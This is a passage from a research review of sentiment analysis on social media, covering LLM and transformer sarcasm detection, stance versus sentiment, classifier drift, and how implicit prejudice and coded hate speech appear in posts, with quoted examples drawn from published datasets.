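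SARC makes such work possible because, as *Representing Social Media Users for Sarcasm Detection* (2018) notes, each comment comes with the earlier comments in its thread and information about its author. Twitter data are harder to use this way because people delete tweets and close accounts. For their earlier paper, *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019), Oprea and Magdy could recover only 701 of Riloff and colleagues' 3,200 tweets together with their writers' timelines.

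### Large language models and fine-tuned transformers

*SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven LLMs on six datasets and concluded that they were worse at detecting sarcasm than smaller fine-tuned models. This was despite the LLMs' broad general knowledge, such as the fact that people dislike waiting at airports. With two labelled examples in the prompt, the best LLM, GPT-4 Turbo, beat RoBERTa on three datasets and lost on the other three.

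The table shows F1 for three of the six. IAC-V1 and IAC-V2 consist of posts from online debates. The last column is recalculated from GPT-4 Turbo's published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Dataset | RoBERTa | GPT-4 Turbo, as published | GPT-4 Turbo, average of both classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAC-V1 | 0.699 | 0.796 | 0.70 |
| IAC-V2 | 0.807 | 0.772 | 0.74 |
| iSarcasmEval | 0.635 | 0.523 | 0.70 |

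The recalculation matters because the published figures for GPT-4 Turbo and RoBERTa do not seem to measure the same thing. GPT-4 Turbo's figures cover only the sarcastic class. RoBERTa's figures must be calculated differently, at least on the same iSarcasmEval tweets, because otherwise its precision and recall would imply an accuracy of 91%, and Zhang and colleagues report 78.9%. If RoBERTa's figures are averages over both classes, GPT-4 Turbo matched it on IAC-V1, did worse on IAC-V2 and did better on iSarcasmEval. The published results are therefore weak evidence that fine-tuned models were better overall.

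Many LLMs flagged nearly everything as sarcastic. Given no examples, a small version of Llama 3 labelled almost every iSarcasmEval tweet sarcastic. Claude 3 Haiku, given two examples, found 97% of the sarcastic tweets, but only 16% of the tweets it flagged were sarcastic.

GPT-4 Turbo was more selective, finding 34 of 38 sarcastic tweets and wrongly flagging 58 of 261 sincere ones. Even so, most of the posts it flagged in an ordinary sample would be sincere. If 18 of 1,000 posts were sarcastic, the rate that Riloff and colleagues found in untagged tweets, GPT-4 Turbo would find 16 of them and wrongly flag about 218 sincere posts at the same error rates. Reversing the sentiment of every flagged post would therefore introduce far more errors than it corrected.

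### Whether step-by-step prompts help

Chain-of-thought prompting, in which an LLM writes out its reasoning before it answers, is a common way to improve its answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that it makes LLMs worse at detecting sarcasm. They think people recognise sarcasm as a whole, by intuition, rather than through a series of logical steps. Later results are mixed.

| Study | Model | Test data | F1, plain prompt | F1, step by step |
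|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAM-SD | GPT-4o | Four datasets | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| *Enhancing Sentiment Classification* | GPT-4o-mini | SemEval-2018 | 0.73 | Slightly lower |
| *Enhancing Sentiment Classification* | Gemini 1.5 Flash | SemEval-2018 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Yi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Six datasets | 0.45 | 0.58 |

The large drop for GPT-4o, reported by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *RAM-SD*, supports the argument, but the other large changes go the opposite way. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* helps to explain why. With a plain prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled almost every tweet ironic and correctly identified only 6% of those without irony. When it reasoned first, it identified 38%, so the reasoning mainly corrected a strong bias towards labelling tweets ironic.

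GPT-4o-mini had less of this problem, but reasoning sometimes led it to the wrong answer. One tweet said it was "kind of amazing" that a basketball team had got two good players for one. GPT-4o-mini correctly labelled the tweet as not sarcastic when given a plain prompt. With a step-by-step prompt, it labelled the tweet sarcastic, on the weak grounds that the trade was surprisingly good for one side and so "could be seen as ironic".

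So how people recognise sarcasm may have little bearing on whether a model should reason about it. The effect of reasoning seems to depend on which mistakes the model makes without it, but four comparisons with older models are not enough to establish this.

More specific instructions sometimes work better than a general request to think step by step. Zhou and colleagues tried a prompt called chain of contradiction, which raised GPT-4o's average F1 from 0.68 to 0.71. Yi and colleagues developed IDADP, which uses three prompts based on definitions and features of irony and takes the majority answer. It raised GPT-3.5's average from 0.45 to 0.71, close to the 0.73 to 0.74 of their fine-tuned transformers. But in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, IDADP averaged 0.67, no better than GPT-4o with a plain prompt.

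### Systems that combine several prompts

Several recent systems divide the task among "agents", separate LLM prompts with different roles. Zhou and colleagues' RAM-SD first looks up six labelled posts similar to the one being classified, three sarcastic and three sincere, and an LLM explains each label. A planning agent then chooses one of three approaches, depending on whether the possible sarcasm relies on a violated expectation, outside knowledge or simple irony. Other agents examine the literal meaning, the rhetoric and the situation, and a final agent decides whether the post is sarcastic.

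All the agents use GPT-4o, so comparing them with GPT-4o alone shows what the extra steps add. The figures are F1 scores averaged over both classes.

| Method | SemEval-2018 | TV dialogue (MUStARD) | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| CAF-I, another multi-agent system | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| RAM-SD without labelled examples | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
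| RAM-SD | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The agents account for most of the gain over GPT-4o, and the labelled examples add about three points on average. On TV dialogue, the examples made no difference and RAM-SD did worse than CAF-I. The examples may also teach the system how particular annotators apply the label, which would raise its score without making it better at recognising what writers mean.

*World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (Inoshita and Mizuno, 2025) presents a system whose decisions are easier to inspect. One agent rates the literal sentiment of a post from −1 to +1. Another generates a situation in which someone might write the post, and a third estimates how people would normally feel in it. For "Great, another three hours at the airport", the literal rating might be +0.8 and the expected feeling −0.7, a gap of 1.5.

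People can sincerely enjoy what most dislike, so another agent estimates whether the writer intended sarcasm, and a simple statistical model combines these numbers into a probability. Inoshita and Mizuno report better results than earlier methods on several benchmarks. But the system generates the situation from the text alone, so it cannot reliably determine whether "your team played well today" followed a win or a defeat.

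A correct label does not guarantee a correct interpretation either. Yi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to reword ironic tweets literally. One woman had tweeted, "I think my husband has lost the ability to find the kitchen." By her own account, she was asking for a cup of tea, but GPT-3.5 reworded the tweet to say that her husband seemed to have trouble locating the kitchen.

*SocialNLI* (Deo, Sanders and Van Durme, 2025) tested explanations more systematically, using sarcastic and ironic dialogue from the TV series *Friends*. Models wrote arguments for and against possible conclusions about the characters, and people checked the arguments for accuracy. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering, scored 85.2% and GPT-4o 80.4%, compared with 92.6% for humans. The test covered only 27 conclusions, so the gap between o1 and humans amounts to about two conclusions.

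GPT-4o and o1 date from 2024, and models have improved greatly since then, so these scores probably underestimate what the best current models can do. But missing context and inconsistent labels will limit better models too.

### Hinglish, Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin

Most sarcasm datasets are in English, but many people mix languages in a single post. *Small Wins Big* (Majumder and Sen, 2026) tested sarcasm detectors on Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. DistilBERT, a small transformer trained on English examples and then on 2,342 Hinglish ones, reached 84% accuracy. The best of four open LLMs, Llama 3.1, reached 62% with a few examples in the prompt. Without examples, all four did worse in Hinglish than in English. Phi 4, for instance, scored 69% in English and 60% in Hinglish.

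The comparison favours DistilBERT. The test items were headlines from the satirical site The Onion and the news site HuffPost, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had translated into Hinglish. Every Onion headline counted as sarcastic. DistilBERT had trained on thousands of headlines from the same two sites and could learn their house styles, while the LLMs were given at most a few examples. Annotators also rejected 15% of the translations they checked. The study shows that a small amount of suitable training data can help a lot, but it did not test how well any of the models detect sarcasm in posts by Hinglish speakers.

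Achi (2026), in *The Register Gap*, explains that a Nigerian speaker who switches from Standard English to Pidgin in mid-sentence may be signalling sarcasm, rising emotion or solidarity. The words alone may not reveal which. "You don try well well" is warm praise at a graduation, but sarcastic when a customer says it to a mechanic who has returned a car still faulty for the third time.

Achi wrote 30 such items, each with a description of the situation, and tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash identified the language variety correctly in only 10 of them, but in 22 when the prompt included definitions and guidance. Achi argues that misidentifying the variety leads to misunderstanding the meaning.

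The results do not support this argument well. Even without guidance, Flash correctly judged whether an item was ironic in 28 of 29 cases. The descriptions of the situation probably gave it enough information to recognise the irony without identifying the variety. Real posts seldom come with such descriptions. Achi runs a public relations business and designed the test for a commercial product. Achi also wrote all the correct answers, so other Nigerian speakers might disagree with some of them.

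Flash got a combined score of 73.2 for irony, intention, emotion and other aspects, higher than the larger models GPT-5 (67.8) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (65.4). With 30 items, these differences could easily be due to chance.

### When annotators disagree

Song and colleagues point out that subjective tasks often have no single answer on which people agree. For example, the three annotators of the iSarcasm test tweets had a pairwise Cohen's kappa between 0.36 and 0.39, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each annotator called about a quarter of the tweets sarcastic, a kappa of 0.37 means that two of them agreed on roughly 77% of the tweets, compared with 63% by chance.

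Oprea and Magdy chose annotators of the same gender and from the same country, so differences in gender or nationality cannot explain the disagreement. Some tweets gave readers too little information to judge. One of Achi's items, "Dem don start again", comes without a description of the situation, so nobody can tell what the speaker intended. Most sarcasm datasets do not allow "cannot tell" as an answer, so annotators who are unsure have to guess, and the majority guess is recorded as the correct label.

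A single right answer is easier to defend when the question is what the writer meant. The writer usually knows, and anyone who reads the post differently has misunderstood it. But if the question is how a post comes across, readers who disagree may all be right about their own reactions.

A score against a majority label therefore measures how well a detector predicts the judgement of a particular group of readers, including their mistakes about what writers meant. A detector that correctly identified the writer's intention in every tweet in the iSarcasm test set would have an F1 of only 0.616 against the annotators' majority label, because that is how well the two sets of labels match.

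A majority label also doesn't show how divided the annotators were. A tweet that two of three annotators found sarcastic gets the same label as one that all three did. Song and colleagues note that some researchers now compare a model's output with the whole spread of human ratings. By that comparison, a model that gave the divided tweet a 67% probability of sarcasm would do better than one that gave it 100%.

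The right label depends on what a study is for. Oprea and Magdy suggest that the writer's intention matters for measuring opinion, and that how different audiences might read a post also matters for detecting hate speech. Someone who repeats a prejudiced remark to mock it does not hold the opinion it expresses, but readers who miss the sarcasm will still see a prejudiced remark.

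## Posts whose sentiment depends on target, topic or community

Sincere posts can be as hard to score as sarcastic ones. "The steering is unpredictable" is a complaint, while "The story was unpredictable" is usually praise, though neither contains irony or negation. To label such posts correctly, a classifier has to consider what the post is about, and sometimes who wrote it and what its readers already know.

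### Word sense and topic

The two uses of "unpredictable" come from Mukherjee (2012), in *Sentiment Analysis*. A word-list program gives the word a single rating, so it must get at least one use wrong. A classifier fine-tuned on film reviews would probably learn that the word is praise and mislabel its use about the car. Mukherjee's other example, "Go read the book", recommends the book in a book review but dismisses the film in a film review.

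Some words also have unrelated senses. Mohammad (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis*, contrasts a mother who hugged her daughter with a pipeline that "hugged the state border". The word list SentiWordNet, which Poria and colleagues describe, rates each sense of a word separately, but a program using it still has to work out which sense the writer meant. A transformer can use the neighbouring words to tell the two uses of "hugged" apart, but those words don't help when a post reads only "This is sick". The post could be about a guitar solo or animal cruelty, and VADER rates "sick" as negative in both cases.

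### Slang and emoji

Social-media posts are full of forms that dictionaries lack, such as "happeee" and "lmao". One remedy is to build a word list from the posts themselves. Researchers collect posts that end in a happy or sad emoticon, treat the emoticon as the label, and compare how often each word appears with each label. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, use this measure of association, called pointwise mutual information:

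PMI(w, label) = log₂ [ freq(w, label) × N / (freq(w) × freq(label)) ]

Here N is the number of words in the collection and freq is the number of occurrences. Suppose half of all the words come from happy posts and half from sad ones, and "sick" occurs 150 times in the happy half and 50 times in the sad half. If the word had no connection with either label, it would occur 100 times in each. Its association is log₂(150/100) = +0.58 with happy posts and log₂(50/100) = −1 with sad ones, so the list would rate it positive. A list built from posts about illness would probably rate it negative. The accuracy of such a list therefore depends on how closely the people who wrote its source posts match the people under study.

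Emoji cause a similar problem. The standalone version of VADER replaces each emoji with a short description and scores the words in it. It counts the loudly crying face as negative because of the word "crying", although many people use that emoji to mean that they are laughing. The NLTK version ignores emoji, so two researchers who both report using VADER can get different labels for the same post.

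Sometimes a post uses standard words, but its sentiment depends on the writer's loyalties, which are unknown. Mukherjee treats a post about watching "Barca DESTROY Ac Milan" as positive, but a Milan supporter could have written it in despair. Annotators from different countries may also label the same post differently because, as Mohammad notes, people in some parts of the world view dating and alcohol much more negatively than people elsewhere.

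### World knowledge and reported events

"He is a Frankenstein" contains no evaluative word, so a classifier has to associate the name with a monster to recognise the insult. Song and colleagues give the example of a post wishing for "another Einstein in our time", which implies that the present lacks genius. They consider broad knowledge a strength of LLMs but warn that a model may generate false claims that support its interpretation of a post.

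Other posts don't name their subject. About 28% of the tweets that Mohammad and colleagues collected about Hillary Clinton contained neither her first name nor her surname. For example, one user wrote of planning to vote for the wife of Monica Lewinsky's ex-boyfriend. Of the tweets about legalising abortion, 67% did not mention abortion, "pro-life" or "pro-choice". A study that collects posts by searching for such keywords would miss these opinions, however accurate its classifier.

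News reports can describe terrible events without expressing the writer's feelings. "The war in Syria has created a refugee crisis" may come from a newsreader, but VADER labels it negative because of "war" and "crisis". Mohammad argues that developers have to decide in advance whether such a post counts as negative or neutral. Without that decision, a rise in negative posts about refugees could mean growing hostility, growing sympathy or more news.

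### Two targets in one post

VADER's score of −0.49 for "The food is great, but the service is horrible" is reasonable for the sentence as a whole but wrong for the food. Poria and colleagues point out that scoring whole sentences assumes that each expresses one sentiment towards one thing. Even "Samsung is better than Nokia" breaks this assumption, because it is positive for one company and negative for the other.

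Target-based sentiment analysis scores a text separately for each target. If T is the text and G the target, the task is to find Sentiment(T | G) instead of Sentiment(T). When the targets are features of a product, such as its battery, researchers call the task aspect-based sentiment analysis. A common method gives BERT the sentence followed by the name of the target, once for each target. For example, a sentence about a restaurant is entered once with "food" and once with "service", and the model learns to give different answers.

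Scoring sentiment separately for each target avoids averaging praise and criticism. This matters for posts that compare social groups, where a single score may hide which group the writer prefers. It does not help the classifier recognise unstated opinions.

### Facts that imply an evaluation

"The battery lasted an hour" is a statement of fact, but a buyer would read it as a complaint. Researchers call this implicit sentiment. In *Learning Implicit Sentiment in Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis with Supervised Contrastive Pre-Training*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2021) measured how common it is in two standard collections of reviews. They classed a case as implicit if the sentence had no opinion word about the target, as in "The waiter poured water on my hand and walked away". By this definition, 27.5% of the restaurant cases and 30.1% of the laptop cases were implicit. Both collections include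 a neutral class, so some of these cases may express no sentiment.

The table shows the accuracy of a standard fine-tuned BERT and of Li and colleagues' own method, SCAPT, on the two kinds of case.

| Model | Restaurants, explicit | Restaurants, implicit | Laptops, explicit | Laptops, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 89.2% | 65.5% | 81.5% | 69.5% |
| BERT with SCAPT | 94.4% | 72.3% | 84.7% | 77.6% |

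SCAPT further trains BERT on about two million sentences from five-star and one-star reviews. Each sentence is labeled with its review's rating, and the training gives sentences with the same label similar representations. If a sentence in a one-star review says a waiter spilled water, its representation would end up close to those of sentences that call the service awful. This training narrowed the gap for laptops from 12 points to 7 but left a 22-point gap for restaurants.

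An LLM can instead reason from general knowledge. Fei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning Implicit Sentiment with Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tried "Try the tandoori salmon!" on 20 existing classifiers, and almost all called it neutral. Their method, THOR, asks three questions in turn:

1. Which aspect of the salmon does the sentence concern? (Its taste.)
2. What is the implied opinion of that aspect, and why? (It is good enough to recommend.)
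3. What is the sentiment towards the salmon? (Positive.)

The next table gives F1, multiplied by 100, on the implicit cases. Flan-T5 is an open model from Google, here with 11 billion parameters.

| Model and prompt | Restaurants | Laptops |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, direct question | 45.3 | 33.7 |
| Flan-T5, "let's think step by step" | 47.4 | 35.7 |
| Flan-T5, THOR | 52.8 | 40.8 |
| GPT-3, THOR | 76.6 | 73.1 |
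| Flan-T5 fine-tuned, direct question | 75.1 | 78.9 |
| Flan-T5 fine-tuned, THOR | 79.7 | 82.4 |

The three questions added about seven points without fine-tuning and about four with it. Fei and colleagues advertise a much larger gain of about 50 points, but that figure compares GPT-3 using THOR with a small BERT model not trained on the task. Model size could explain most of the difference. Their claim to beat the best fine-tuned system by over six points is also doubtful, because the BERT scores they list as F1 on implicit cases are the accuracies from Li and colleagues' paper. The method also needs a capable model. With a version of Flan-T5 about one fortieth the size, fine-tuned THOR scored nine points lower on laptops than a direct question.

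Current LLMs know far more and reason far better than GPT-3, which dates from 2020, so they are probably much more capable than its scores suggest. These two test sets leave limited room for improvement, though, because most of GPT-3's remaining errors came from faulty labels.

Later methods try to catch faulty reasoning. *Application of Multiple Chain-of-Thought in Contrastive Reasoning for Implicit Sentiment Analysis* (2025) prompts the LLM to assume a randomly chosen sentiment and explain it, do the same for a different sentiment, and then compare the two explanations. For the battery post, the case for "positive" would have to treat an hour as a long time. *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (2025) keeps THOR's three steps but selects the most reliable final answer from complete chains of reasoning, which avoids voting at every step. Neither method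 can supply a fact that the post leaves out, such as whether the battery is in a laptop, where an hour is poor, or in a small drone, where it might be excellent.

### Sentiment and stance

A correct sentiment label may not show whether the writer supports something. "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", an example from *Stance Detection* (2023), is positive in tone but opposed to Trump. Target-based analysis can handle that post, but stance detection is a broader task. *Cross-Target Stance Detection* (2024) explains that the target of a stance may be an event or a proposition, may be absent from the text, and may differ from the thing the text evaluates. In "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup", an example from Mohammad and colleagues, the writer evaluates Bush, but readers can infer opposition to Donald Trump.

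Mohammad and colleagues labelled 4,163 tweets for both stance and sentiment, which made it possible to measure the difference between the two. At least eight crowd workers judged whether each writer was for or against one of five targets. A few months later, at least five workers judged whether the language was positive or negative, without seeing the target. The researchers left out the 28% of tweets on which fewer than 60% of workers agreed about the stance, so ordinary posts are probably harder to label than the ones they kept.

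| Target | Positive tone | Negative tone | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Climate change is a real concern" | 31% | 50% | 59% | 5% |
| Atheism | 60% | 35% | 17% | 63% |
| Feminist movement | 18% | 77% | 28% | 54% |
| Hillary Clinton | 30% | 66% | 17% | 57% |
| Legalisation of abortion | 26% | 68% | 18% | 58% |

A tweet's sentiment can differ from its writer's stance on the target. "The biggest terror threat in the World is climate change" is negative in tone, but its writer agrees with the target, that climate change is a real concern. If a researcher counted negative tweets as opposition and positive tweets as support, they would report that 50% of the writers of the 564 climate tweets were opposed and 31% were in favour. The true figures are 5% and 59%. For atheism, the same method would underestimate opposition, because many opponents post warmly about their faith.

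Breaking the tweets down by both labels shows how weak the connection is.

| Stance | Positive tone | Negative tone | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 35% | 56% | 9% |
| Against | 30% | 67% | 3% |
| No clear stance | 33% | 55% | 12% |

The first row combines figures from *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media* (Aldayel and Magdy, 2019) and *Stance Detection on Social Media* (Aldayel and Magdy, 2020). The later paper assigns the last row's figures to tweets against the target, which cannot be right. About 262 of those tweets would then have no clear tone. The whole dataset has only 279 tweets with no clear tone, so 17 would be left for the other two rows, but the first row alone has about 90. The figures do fit the tweets with no clear stance, and subtracting the first and last rows from Mohammad and colleagues' totals gives the "against" row. The corrected table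 also matches the published Cramér's V of 0.12, a measure of association that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

More than half of the supportive tweets in this dataset are negative in tone. Because most of the tweets oppose their target, a positive tweet is more likely to come from an opponent (about 48%) than from a supporter (about 28%).

A better sentiment classifier would not solve this. Mohammad and colleagues tested how well human sentiment labels, standing in for a perfect classifier, predicted stance. For each target they chose the more successful of two rules, "positive means in favour" or "positive means against". The scores are the average F1 for the two stances, multiplied by 100.

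| Method | All targets pooled | Average of the five targets |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess each target's most common stance | 65.2 | 40.1 |
| Perfect sentiment labels | 57.2 | 53.1 |
| Perfect sentiment labels, plus whether the opinion is about the target | 59.6 | 56.1 |
| Simple classifier trained on stance labels | 69.0 | 58.0 |

On the pooled tweets, predicting stance from perfect knowledge of the tone did worse than always guessing the most common stance. A classifier trained only on short sequences of words and characters did better than both. A slightly extended version still scored only 43.0 on tweets whose opinion was about something other than the target, compared with 75.0 on the rest.

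Tone matches opinion more closely on some topics than on others. *Disentangled VAD Representations via a Variational Framework for Political Stance Detection* (2025) found that in P-Stance, a set of tweets about American politicians, supporters mostly wrote positively and opponents negatively. Tone may be a better guide to opinions of a person than to opinions on an issue such as climate change. It is a poor guide when both sides have reason to be angry. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel--Palestine Conflict on Telegram* argues that sentiment analysis fails systematically on channels aligned with either side, because they describe the same events from opposing positions.

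Aldayel and Magdy found the same mismatch in 6,324 replies on antisemitism, gender, immigration and LGBTQ issues. Annotators saw the preceding tweet when they labelled each reply. On LGBTQ issues, 30% of the replies were negative in tone but only 7% expressed opposition, so treating negative tone as opposition would have overstated opposition about fourfold. Replies could also be positive in tone but express opposition, as in "Thank you for protecting our border", which was addressed to Trump and was against immigration.

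LLMs allow a more direct approach, since a researcher can name the target in the prompt and ask for the writer's stance on it. The researcher has to choose the target carefully, because a writer who supports legal abortion is "in favour" if the target is legalisation and "against" if it is the pro-life movement.

### Changes over time and between platforms

An unchanged classifier can become less accurate as the posts it classifies change. Suppose 90% of tweets containing "sick" were negative when a classifier was trained, but only 40% are now. If the classifier labels every tweet containing the word as negative, its accuracy on those tweets falls from 90% to 40%. If 2% of all posts contain the word, overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point, so a routine check might miss the problem. But the errors would be concentrated among people who use the word in its new sense, who may well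 be younger than average.

The balance of opinion can also change while words keep their meanings. Mohammad and colleagues sorted their tweets by date and used the earliest 70% for training. Among the climate tweets, 53.7% of the earlier ones were in favour, compared with 72.8% of the later ones. A classifier that kept the earlier proportions when labelling the later tweets would understate support by 19 percentage points.

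Moving a classifier to another kind of text can cause a much larger drop. BERT, trained on film reviews without a neutral class, failed on 94.6% of CheckList's neutral sentences. But a change of platform does not always matter much. The best SemEval classifiers of 2014, trained on tweets, performed about as well on LiveJournal posts. Comparing the posts and labels is therefore more informative than knowing that the platform has changed.

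Cortis and Davis (2020) reviewed 485 studies in *Over a Decade of Social Opinion Mining* and noted that models need constant updating as streams of posts change. Unlabelled posts can help with this. Mohammad and colleagues raised their stance classifier's pooled score from 69.1 to 70.3 by adding word representations learned from unlabelled tweets on the same topics. Such text can show that people now use "sick" in the same contexts as "brilliant". Someone still has to label a sample of recent posts to measure how often the classifier is wrong.

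## Implicit prejudice and why a sentiment score does not capture it

VADER gives "She writes good English" a score of +0.44. It gives "For an immigrant, she writes good English" the same score because it has no rating for any of the added words, but those words imply that immigrants usually write English badly. Better handling of negation, sarcasm or slang would not help, because the writer may sincerely mean the compliment and the prejudice lies in an assumption behind it.

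### Three meanings of "implicit bias"

The term "implicit bias" can mean an automatic attitude in a person, prejudice that a text implies, or a skew in a classifier. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Psychologists usually use "implicit prejudice" to mean an automatic attitude, a quick association of a group with good or bad qualities, which the person may not endorse. The best-known measure is the Implicit Association Test, which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced in 1998. In the race version, participants sort faces and words with two keys. In one round, Black faces share a key with unpleasant words and white faces share a key with pleasant ones. The other round swaps the pairing. The score is essentially the difference between a person's average response times in the two rounds, divided by the standard deviation of those times. Someone who averages 750 milliseconds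 in one round and 850 in the other, with a standard deviation of 250, scores 100 / 250 = 0.4.

A post contains no response times. Its writer may have spent ten minutes choosing the words or copied them from someone else, and people with different automatic attitudes can write the same sentence. Even the test is weak evidence about a person after a single sitting, because scores from two sittings correlate at only about 0.5.

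Researchers also dispute how well the test predicts behaviour. A 2009 review by Greenwald and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.27 between test scores and behaviour. A 2013 review by Oswald and colleagues, which covered studies of race and ethnicity, found a correlation of about 0.15. These correlations account for about 7% and 2% of the variation in behaviour between people.

*The Bias of Crowds* (Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg, 2017) argues that the test measures places better than individuals. Average scores for regions are more stable than individual scores and correlate more strongly with outcomes such as racial gaps in health. Payne and colleagues infer that the test largely reflects associations that a person's surroundings bring to mind. Connor and Evers objected in 2020 that averaging many scores cancels out noise, so regional averages would also be stable if the test measured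 lasting individual attitudes with a lot of error. Both explanations rely on large numbers of test scores, so neither shows how to infer one person's automatic attitude from a post.

Classifier bias is a property of a program, such as a tendency to flag harmless posts in one dialect more often than in another. It can affect posts that contain no prejudice.

### What counts as implicit prejudice in a post

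A post contains implicit prejudice if it meets three conditions:

- Readers can infer from it a demeaning view of a social group, for example that its members are inferior, dangerous, out of place or suited only to a limited role.
- The writer relies on that view and is not just reporting, mocking or rejecting it.
- The post contains no slurs or open hostility.

The post about the immigrant's English meets all three. The definition does not require the writer to intend harm or even notice the implication.

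It is unclear whose judgment of a remark should count. In *Finding Microaggressions in the Wild* (2019), Breitfeller, Ahn and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate how offensive they found comments. Women and non-binary workers tended to rate a set of 59 subtly sexist remarks as more offensive than men did, and this gap was larger than the gap for openly offensive comments. But some of the remarks offended men more, so the readers most alert to an implication are not always members of the group it concerns.

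Research datasets use labels that overlap with implicit prejudice but do not match it, so results for these labels apply only partly to it. The annotators for *Latent Hatred* (2021), a collection of tweets, had to look for implicit hate speech, defined as an attack on a person or group that does not rely on explicit keywords. This label may miss backhanded compliments, which may not seem like attacks. *Implicitly Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder, 2021) defines implicit abuse as abuse without clearly abusive words such as "scum". Its examples include open accusations of crime against whole groups, which are too hostile to count as implicit prejudice here, and "You sing like a dying bird", which insults one person rather than a group.

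### Forms of implicit prejudice

Some stereotypes sound flattering. "Jews are good at making money", an example from Wiegand and colleagues, credits a group with a skill, but it treats the group's members as alike and echoes old accusations of greed. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) notes that associating women with "attractive" can also lead to discrimination if it weakens their association with "professional".

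Benevolent sexism is a well-studied form of flattering prejudice. In the 1990s the psychologists Peter Glick and Susan Fiske argued that sexism has a hostile side and a benevolent side. Benevolent sexists admire women for qualities such as purity or tenderness, then use that admiration to justify protecting them or restricting their roles. According to *Divided by discipline?* (2024), a review of research on online sexism, such views can feel positive to those who hold them because they involve affection and protectiveness.

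Glick and Fiske's theory divides each side into three themes. Most of the examples in the table come from Jha and Mamidi (2017), in *When does a Compliment become Sexist?*

| Theme | Hostile | Benevolent |
|---|---|---|
| Paternalism | "Women should stay at home." | "Women are like flowers who need to be cherished!" |
| Differences between men and women | "Women are incompetent at work." | "It's so good that I thought your brother wrote it!" |
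| Sexuality | The view that women use sex to manipulate men | "What is man without the love of a woman!" |

Hostile and benevolent sexism differ in tone, but In-Mind's *Just a compliment?* reports that men and women who score high on one tend to score high on the other, across cultures. A person's friendly posts about women are therefore poor evidence that the person has no hostile views of women.

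A microaggression is an everyday remark that subtly expresses prejudice against a member of a marginalised group. Breitfeller and colleagues collected 2,934 accounts of such remarks from a website where people report their own experiences. "But where are you from, originally?" treats someone as a foreigner in their own country. "Oh, you work at an office? I bet you're a secretary" assumes that a woman has a junior job. The researchers sorted 1,300 accounts by theme, and half involved attributing a stereotype to a person, treating them as foreign or treating them as abnormal. They quote a dictionary definition that describes microaggressions as often unconscious, but the annotators saw only the accounts and could not check what the speaker was thinking.

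A sentence can also take a demeaning view for granted. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel et al., 2019) discusses the statement "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", from which most listeners infer that women are less qualified. Removing the negation does not remove this assumption, because "we should lower our standards to hire more women" also implies that hiring more women requires lower standards. A classifier could therefore correctly identify the scope of "shouldn't" and still miss the prejudice.

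Complaints about unfair treatment can work in a similar way. In *Covert hate speech analysed automatically*, Baider, Szczepaniak-Kozak and colleagues studied Polish comments about Ukrainians for self-victimisation, a form of covert hate in which writers present their own group as the victim. In the invented example "We wait months for a doctor, but they never have to wait", the writer complains about waiting times and implies that the newcomers are taking something that belongs to others.

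Coded terms have a meaning that insiders know and outsiders may miss. In *Cracking the Code*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) sort the wording of implicit hate speech into six types: irony, metaphor, puns, idioms, abbreviations and argot, the private vocabulary of a community. "WPWW", for instance, stands for "White Pride World Wide". Chinese users sometimes replace an offensive word with harmless characters that sound similar to get past automatic filters. A word-list program would give such a term no score, or score its harmless meaning.

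Some coded posts contain no unusual words. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The Atlantic is actually a big cup of bubble tea", which can allude to enslaved people thrown overboard during the slave trade. A classifier must connect the image with the event to identify the group. General background helps only a little. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (Brook and Markov, 2025), adding background written by an LLM to the tweets in *Latent Hatred* raised detection scores by at most three or four points.

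Ironic praise can become a coded insult. Dutch-speaking extremists use *kansparel*, roughly "pearl of opportunity", as an offensive word for an immigrant. *Multilingual Cross-domain Perspectives on Online Hate Speech* (De Smedt, Jaki and colleagues, 2018) quotes a tweet thanking the German chancellor Angela Merkel for another *kansparel*. Chinese users have turned "little fairy", once a compliment for a beautiful woman, into a misogynistic term. Once a community has adopted such a word, its members can recognise the insult without working out the irony each time, but a classifier trained on other people's posts will probably treat the word as praise.

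Sarcasm may matter less for finding prejudice than its effect on sentiment scores suggests. Wiegand and colleagues examined 500 implicitly abusive posts from each of five datasets and, on average, classed only 0.4% as sarcasm, compared with 12.4% as stereotypes and 15.0% as accusations that a group commits crimes or other evil acts. But they could not classify 23.9% of the posts, often because an image or link was missing, and some of these could be sarcastic. Annotators may also have missed sarcastic abuse when they built the datasets.

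### Writing out the implied view

If a prejudice is unstated, people can disagree about whether it is there at all. Writing it out as a sentence at least makes clear what they disagree about. Sap and colleagues developed Social Bias Frames for this purpose. Annotators answer a series of questions about a post:

1. Could the post offend anyone?
2. Did the writer seem to intend offence?
3. Does it contain sexual references?
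4. Does it refer to a social group, or only to individuals?
5. Which group?
6. What does the post imply about the group?
7. Does the writer seem to belong to the group?

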